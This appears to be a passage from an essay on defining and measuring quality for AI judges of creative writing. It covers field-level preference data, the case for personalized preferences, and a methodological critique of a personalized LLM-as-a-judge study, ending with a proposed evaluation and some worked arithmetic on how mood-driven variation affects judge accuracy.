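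A modern version leaves the choice to the people and institutions in a field. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a domain creative if its field, rather than a fixed external standard, decides what is valuable. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including magazine selections, prizes, book deals and public votes. Such records let researchers estimate a Q without first defining good taste. But an editor may buy a novel because they expect it to sell, and Hume's critics would not count that as merit.

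Their results also suggest that a written rubric captures only part of a field's taste. For humor, creative writing and peer review, written criteria and automatic checks accounted for between 61% and 85% of the preference that a model trained directly on the texts could predict. Motwani and colleagues' formal definition gives a rubric score from a strong judge as an example of Q, and such a score would probably miss some of this preference. Spangher, Huang and colleagues found that written criteria missed more of it when more people took part in the judgment. Their approach treats purely personal preference as noise, which makes sense for predicting a prize winner but not for choosing a story for one person.

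### One reader at a time

The remaining answer is to give every reader a separate Q. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging preferences discards differences in expertise, culture and values that determine what is useful to each person. With separate Qs, someone who loves a strange, demanding story doesn't have to compromise with someone who hates it. In the invented example, a judge that learned one reader's preferences could raise its correlation with that reader above 0.36. As a practical first step, Saunders and colleagues suggest having a model list possible criticisms of a text and letting each reader rank the ones they care about.

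In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models of four sizes to predict a particular expert's verdict on a story. They used 48 stories, each with yes-or-no verdicts from three experts on five questions about originality and flexibility. The models' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was between 0.36 and 0.43, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for models trained to write an explanation and a verdict.

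These figures may exaggerate what the judges had learned about each expert. The new method gives the judge a "curiosity score", which measures how much its assessment of a story changes after it reads an expert's explanation. The published formula uses the explanation written by the same expert whose verdict the judge must predict. If that expert wrote that the ending is a cliché, the judge can easily guess the verdict. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say the finished judge receives only the story and the question, but the score as they define it can't be calculated from those alone.

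The judges also distinguished only three expert labels, although more than three experts contributed to the collection. If "expert 1" was a different person for different stories, the judges could not have learned one person's taste. The researchers also trained the judges on four questions and tested them on the fifth, which gave kappas of 0.40 to 0.51. But the stories were presumably the same in training and testing, so this doesn't show that the judges could assess new stories for a familiar reader.

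Measuring a personal gap would require new drafts. A researcher could fit a judge to one reader's verdicts on 50 stories and then have it pick one of four new drafts. The reader would compare this pick with a random draft, having written nothing about either. Repeating this with many readers would show whether personal judges improve on a shared one.

The main objection is that a reader may not have a single stable Q. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that people's feedback may vary partly because their judgments change between occasions. The argument for personalized models includes a similar concession, that a static model can't capture how a person's preferences change with the situation. Someone may want a demanding story on Sunday morning and an easy one after work.

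Changes in a reader's mood affect the gap in the same way as disagreement between readers. Suppose a reader's scores for the same drafts in two different weeks correlate at 0.6. A judge that correlates at 0.8 with the reader's stable taste then correlates at 0.8 × √0.6 = 0.62 with the scores from any one week. With four drafts, the one the judge scores highest is on average 0.82 standard deviations better than a random draft by the reader's stable taste, and 0.64 better by that week's scores. Asking what the reader is in the mood for could recover some of the difference.
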